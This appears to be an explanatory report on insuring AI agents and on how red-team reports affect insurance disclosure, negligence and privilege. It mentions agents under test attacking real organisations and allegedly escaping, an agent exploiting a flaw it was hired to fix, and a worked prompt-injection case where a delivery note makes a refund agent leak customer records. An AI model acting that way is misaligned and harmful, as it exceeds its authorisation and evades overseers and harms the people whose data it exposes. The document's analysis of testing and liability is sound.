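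**Competition can lead insurers to ignore a red-team score even if it predicts losses.** In a soft market, when premiums are falling and cover is plentiful, a business that doesn't want a week-long red-team exercise can go to an insurer that doesn't require one. Trout and colleagues think something similar happened in cyber insurance. They argue that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum requirements, insurers could have spread basic protections much earlier and made the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021 less severe.

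Insurers became strict about security after the losses had arrived. Marsh McLennan lists 12 types of security measure that they came to treat as a minimum. Some insurers had also done little to reward good security through their prices. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* uses cyber insurance filings from California, and had to exclude off-the-shelf policies whose price did not depend on the buyer's revenue, industry or security.

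Competition among insurers also makes it harder to study whether red-team results predict insured losses. US law allows insurers to pool claims data, but many prefer to keep theirs private for an advantage in pricing. Major cyber insurers didn't form a partnership to share data until 2021.

### One thousand policies and three model providers

Even if a score predicted each customer's losses perfectly, the insurer couldn't tell from it how correlated those losses are. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. The expected total is $1 million a year however the failures are related, but losses in the worst years are much larger if failures tend to happen together.

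| Cause of the failures | Typical year | Worst year in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer's agent fails independently | $1 million | $1.9 million |
| Some of the risk comes from three model providers | $0.8 million | About $27 million |
| All the risk comes from one model that every customer uses | Nothing | $100 million |

In the middle row, each of the three providers supplies 270 of the customers and has a 0.2% chance a year of a defect that hits all 270 at once. The rest of these customers' 1% risk comes from their own independent failures. The other 190 customers share no risk, but the worst year in 200 still costs about 14 times as much as it would if all failures were independent. An insurer that tested all 1,000 agents separately would find the same 1% risk in every row, and could badly underestimate the capital it needs.

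Red teaming could reveal some of the connection between customers' risks if insurers used it differently. An insurer could take each attack that worked on one customer's agent and, with permission, try it on a sample of other customers' agents. If the same attacks nearly always work on agents that share a model, the insurer should treat those agents as close to a single risk.

This would miss some shared causes. Trout and colleagues point out that three companies provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, and that a single court ruling could increase the liability of many businesses at once. Agents from different companies may also trigger failures in one another, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time, and they want red teams to test groups of agents as well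 as single ones.

Most developers keep a second model provider in reserve, and providers usually patch weaknesses quickly, both of which reduce the current accumulation risk from AI. Trout and colleagues think this risk is low or manageable for now, because insurers can exclude it or set low coverage limits, but they expect that to change quickly as businesses depend more on a few providers.

### How insurers responded to the 2026 incidents

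When AI agents under test attacked real organisations in the summer of 2026, insurers responded mainly by reviewing their policy wording. Reuters interviewed eight executives, as well as analysts, and found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE, for example, still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

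The difficult cases have no conventional attacker. A company might give an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent might exploit one of them and expose sensitive data. Many cyber policies require a security event such as unauthorised access, but the company authorised this agent. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organisations. Others may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber loss.

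*Viewpoint* (Phillips, 2026), an opinion article in Insurance Journal, describes insurers as less accommodating than Reuters does. More than 60 property and casualty insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all have used them. Phillips worries that insurers could use broad exclusions to reject even claims that result mainly from human error. The accounts are compatible because Reuters was describing cyber insurers, while the filings come from a wider group.

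None of the changes that Reuters describes would help an insurer to tell a safe agent from a dangerous one.

### Losses too large for ordinary insurers

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope, with some strain, with AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They expect almost no private cover for losses above about $50 billion, and suggest covering those in layers, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. There, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the next layer.

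The leading AI developers could form a mutual and insure one another. They are too few to spread the risk very far, but each would have a strong reason to check the others' safety. Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. These bonds are expensive and provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

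The government would cover the largest losses and could demand security measures or premiums in return. Without them, a guarantee can encourage carelessness. Trout and colleagues describe the US terrorism insurance programme, created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has had this effect.

They also suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. These scores could be valuable because no private tester could produce them. But insurers couldn't check them against claims, because it would take about 65 catastrophes to confirm even a score that identified developers with twice the risk.

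## Can a red-team report be used against the company that commissioned it?

Yes. An insurer can use the report to contest a claim, and someone suing the company can use it to show that managers knew about a danger. It can also be the company's best defence if the managers acted on its findings.

The shop's 300 clean attempts all went through the chat window. Suppose the shop later pays for a second test that includes couriers' delivery notes.

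| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Testers hide an instruction in a delivery note, and the refund agent sends them another customer's order history. They rate the finding as serious and recommend limiting the agent to one customer's records |
| 9 March | A manager postpones the $10,000 repair until after the summer sale |
| 1 May | The shop renews its insurance, attaching the old report of 300 clean attempts but not the new one |
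| 14 August | A thief uses a similar note to steal 20,000 customers' records, at a cost of $2 million |

Courts developed most of the relevant law for other kinds of evidence, so applying it to a red-team report usually means arguing by analogy.

### What the shop had to tell its insurer

In the UK, the *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business to make a "fair presentation of the risk" before an insurance contract begins, and a renewal normally counts as a new contract. The shop must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision whether to take the risk and on what terms. A proven route to other customers' records looks material, whether or not a court has considered AI. The shop probably needn't disclose the general fact that language models can be tricked, because the Act presumes that insurers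 know what is common knowledge.

A company cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody told the employee who filled in the form. It knows what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, and it ought to know what a reasonable search would reveal. The search can extend to information that outsiders hold, such as the red-team firm. The Act also treats people as knowing something if they suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who cancelled the second test for fear of what it would find might therefore be no better off than one who read the report.

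Attaching the old report doesn't make up for leaving out the new one, even though the old one is accurate. The shop also couldn't bury the finding in hundreds of transcripts, because the disclosure has to be reasonably clear and accessible. The Act does allow a shorter disclosure, if it gives the insurer enough information to show that it needs to ask more questions. The shop might meet this standard by writing that one serious finding has been open since March and that the report is available on request.

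To get a remedy, the insurer must show that it would have refused the policy or offered different terms. Before the Act, its only remedy was to cancel the whole contract. The official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* explain that proportionate remedies have replaced this in most cases. If the shop hid the finding deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can still cancel the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium. Otherwise, the outcome depends on what the insurer would have done:

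- If it would have charged $25,000 instead of $10,000, it pays 10,000/25,000, or 40%, of the claim. The shop gets $800,000 of its $2 million.
- If it would have made the repair a condition of covering leaks, it can treat the policy as containing that condition, and the shop may get nothing.

An underwriter who knew about the delivery-note trick would probably have insisted on the repair.

US insurance law varies by state, but insurers generally rely more on the questions they ask. If an applicant gives a false answer that matters to the insurer's decision, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy (cancel it from the start). Applicants usually have less of a duty to volunteer information, but deliberately concealing it can still be fraud.

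### The Travelers case

The nearest precedent is *Travelers v. International Control Services*, a federal case in Illinois. In 2022 the electronics manufacturer International Control Services (ICS) applied to Travelers for cyber insurance. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, ICS allegedly stated that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack that May, Travelers discovered that ICS had used it only on its firewall, not on its server. The law firm Reed Smith (2022) reports that the policy was worth $1 million and that the attack was apparently ICS's second in two years.

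Travelers sued in July to rescind the policy. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports Travelers' argument that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth. In August, as Insurance Journal later reported, the two sides jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from its inception, leaving ICS without cover for any claim. The court did so without having to decide whether Travelers' argument was right. The National Law Review notes that the case is limited to its facts, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a ruling on what counts as a material misstatement.

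The ICS case is also an imperfect analogy for the shop. ICS allegedly gave a false answer about a specific control, whereas the shop can truthfully answer "yes" if its form asks only whether it red-teams its agent. A more detailed form would make the cases more alike. An article on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, recommends that UK insurers ask which controls stop AI agents from reaching data beyond their scope. If the shop answered that its agent can open only one customer's records, the March report would contradict that answer.

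### Weaknesses known before the policy began

Even an honest application doesn't guarantee payment. In the UK and the United States, liability policies often exclude claims arising from circumstances that the policyholder knew about before cover began and should have expected to lead to a claim. The insurer could cite this exclusion because the shop knew about the weakness two months before renewal. The shop could argue that a weakness is not yet a claim, since nobody had stolen anything by 1 May and most weaknesses never lead to a lawsuit. The insurer would reply that the testers had already opened a customer's records. The result would depend on the policy's wording, so the shop should ask for a clause stating whether the exclusion covers test findings that nobody has exploited.

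Many policies also exclude intentional acts. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a UK disputes firm, suggests that policyholders start by arguing that an agent's autonomous conduct isn't their own intentional wrongdoing, because intent is a state of a human mind. That argument is reasonable when the agent surprises everybody, but it is harder for the shop to make, because its manager decided in writing to leave the weakness open. Postponing a repair is very different from intending a theft, but the insurer can at least point to a human decision.

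### From a finding to a negligence claim

The customers whose records leaked may sue the shop for negligence. Stewarts explains that under UK law, showing that an agent has "gone rogue" is unlikely to be enough. The claimant also has to show that the operator did less than it reasonably should have, either to prevent the breach or to deal with it afterwards.

A formula from American law illustrates why a test report can matter so much here. In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it prevents:

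cost of precaution < probability of loss × size of loss

Before the second test, the shop might reasonably have put the chance of a mass leak at 0.1% a year. That made the expected loss $2,000 a year, so skipping the $10,000 repair wasn't obviously careless. If the test raised that estimate to 5%, the expected loss rose to $100,000. American courts don't all use the formula, and juries rarely do the calculation, but the report makes the manager's decision much harder to defend.

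American courts have already heard evidence from a company's own AI tests. In New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, an expert witness cited internal tests in which the company's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) indicates that the product had not been released, so withholding a product doesn't keep its test results out of court. Gil's *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'* (2026) reports that a jury imposed $375 million in penalties and a judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. But the judge's ruling concerned harm done by Facebook and Instagram, and there is no sign that the chatbot tests decided the case.

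In March 2026, Los Angeles jurors found by 10 votes to 2 that Meta and Google knew their platforms' designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, the ABA Journal reports. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* attributes the success of these claims largely to evidence of the companies' internal conduct. Although these claims concerned social media design, a lawyer could use a red-team report's list of unfixed findings in the same way.

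Lawsuits over AI testing have also begun. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports an allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Four advocacy groups have brought a wider case in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Both cases rest on unproven allegations about harm that agents did during tests, so they may settle little about a company that tested safely and then ignored the result.

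### Can the shop keep the report out of court?

In American civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. One exception, work-product protection, covers documents prepared in anticipation of litigation.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia considered the limits of work-product protection in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* in 2020. The bank Capital One had a standing agreement with Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate incidents. In July 2019 the bank confirmed a data breach, hired a law firm and signed a new agreement for Mandiant to do the same work at the lawyers' direction. Customers who were suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report.

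The court asked whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report anyway. Litigation was clearly likely, but Capital One couldn't show that the report would have been different without the lawyers, because the old and new agreements described the same services. Capital One had first paid Mandiant from a fund for "business critical" expenses and had sent the report to its board, regulators, auditor and dozens of employees. The court ordered Capital One to hand over the report. According to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*, a magistrate judge's earlier order had treated the report's wide distribution as a sign of a business purpose, though not necessarily as giving up protection.

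The shop's March report looks even easier to obtain, because the shop commissioned it for ordinary business reasons when nobody was threatening to sue. This is an inference from Capital One, which isn't binding on other American courts. English law leads to a similar answer, since it protects such a report only if litigation was reasonably in prospect and the report was prepared mainly for it.

A California court has ruled on whether AI tests must be disclosed, though the tests were the plaintiffs'. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors claimed that ChatGPT had learned from their books, and their lawyers had prompted it for summaries. Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had to disclose the tests they relied on in their complaint but could withhold those that didn't support it, because the prompts revealed the lawyers'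 thinking. A company might use this ruling to protect tests that its lawyers design after a loss, but the argument would be much weaker for a routine red-team exercise by engineers.

Adding a lawyer's name to an email doesn't by itself make it privileged. HaystackID's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* describes an American court's view of OpenAI staff messages about model safety and training. Some mentioned legal advice without revealing its content, and the court found that certain withheld material lacked the basic signs of privilege. Even if the report were privileged, the weakness it describes would not be, and the shop would still have to tell a UK insurer about it.

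### Records that help the company

Suppose the shop had instead restricted the agent's access within a week and repeated the attack to check the fix. If a thief later found a different route, the dated records would be good evidence, though not proof, that the shop had taken reasonable steps. A claimant could still argue that the tests were too narrow, but without records the shop would have little evidence beyond its managers' memories. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises American companies to document their risk controls because jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable. As part of its response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI has already cited the technical report it published and the independent report it commissioned.

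Records also help a claims adjuster, who decides for the insurer what happened and what the policy covers. The adjuster could search the shop's logs for instructions like the one in the March report to find out when the thefts began and whether one trick caused them all. Whether they share a cause affects how many deductibles the shop has to pay. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims, and arrange in advance for AI specialists to respond to incidents.

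### Do these rules discourage testing?

In *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, Vanian (2026) describes how internal research became a liability for Meta. In *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, Eberly suggests that legal risk may make some leaders less willing to support research that could expose harm. Neither article measures how much testing companies have given up.

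Legal risk is a weak reason for a company to avoid testing if it repairs what it finds. Not testing is also risky, since a court may decide that a careful company would have tested. The rules are harder on AI developers, because testers can nearly always find another jailbreak and no developer can repair them all. After a loss, the relevant finding will look like an obvious warning, even if it was one of 400. A developer can protect itself somewhat by recording why it repaired some weaknesses first, but the legal risk also gives it a reason to keep the findings vague.

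In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods drew on more than 60 interviews and found that American lawyers often told cybersecurity investigators not to put recommendations in writing, or to write no report at all. The investigations still took place, but companies had less to learn from. The same could easily happen with AI red teaming.

### Proposed remedies

**Privileged testing** would put lawyers in charge of red teaming so companies could look for faults without creating evidence against themselves. After *Capital One*, this is unlikely to work for routine tests in the United States unless legislators create a new protection. Privileged testing would also encourage the secrecy that Schwarcz and colleagues describe. Insurers and auditors can't get assurance from a report the company won't show them. Trout and colleagues suggest a narrower form of confidentiality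 through a voluntary database of anonymised incidents, modelled on NASA's system for aviation.

**Summary scores** would give insurers the numbers of attempted attacks, successful attacks and serious findings still open, without the transcripts. In the UK, a summary that flagged the March finding might meet the duty of fair presentation, but an attack success rate alone might not reveal it. Claimants could still ask the shop for the full report.

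A developer may sue outside researchers who test its models without permission, or close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to promise not to do either to researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Such promises bind only the developers that make them, and in October 2024 the US government declined to create a copyright exemption for this kind of research. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed standard flaw reports and a way to send them to every affected developer. A safe harbour doesn't protect the developer, which can no longer claim ignorance of a flaw once it has received a report about it.

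**Repair periods** seem the most promising for the shop. An insurer could guarantee cover for 60 days after a finding, provided the shop reported it promptly and began the repair. The shop would then have a reason to test and a deadline for acting on the result. If no complete repair existed, it could meet the deadline by removing the agent's access to other customers' records. The guarantee would have expired on 1 May, before the August theft. It would bind only the insurer. A customer whose records leaked on day 30 could still sue the shop, but the shop would have insurance to pay the claim.
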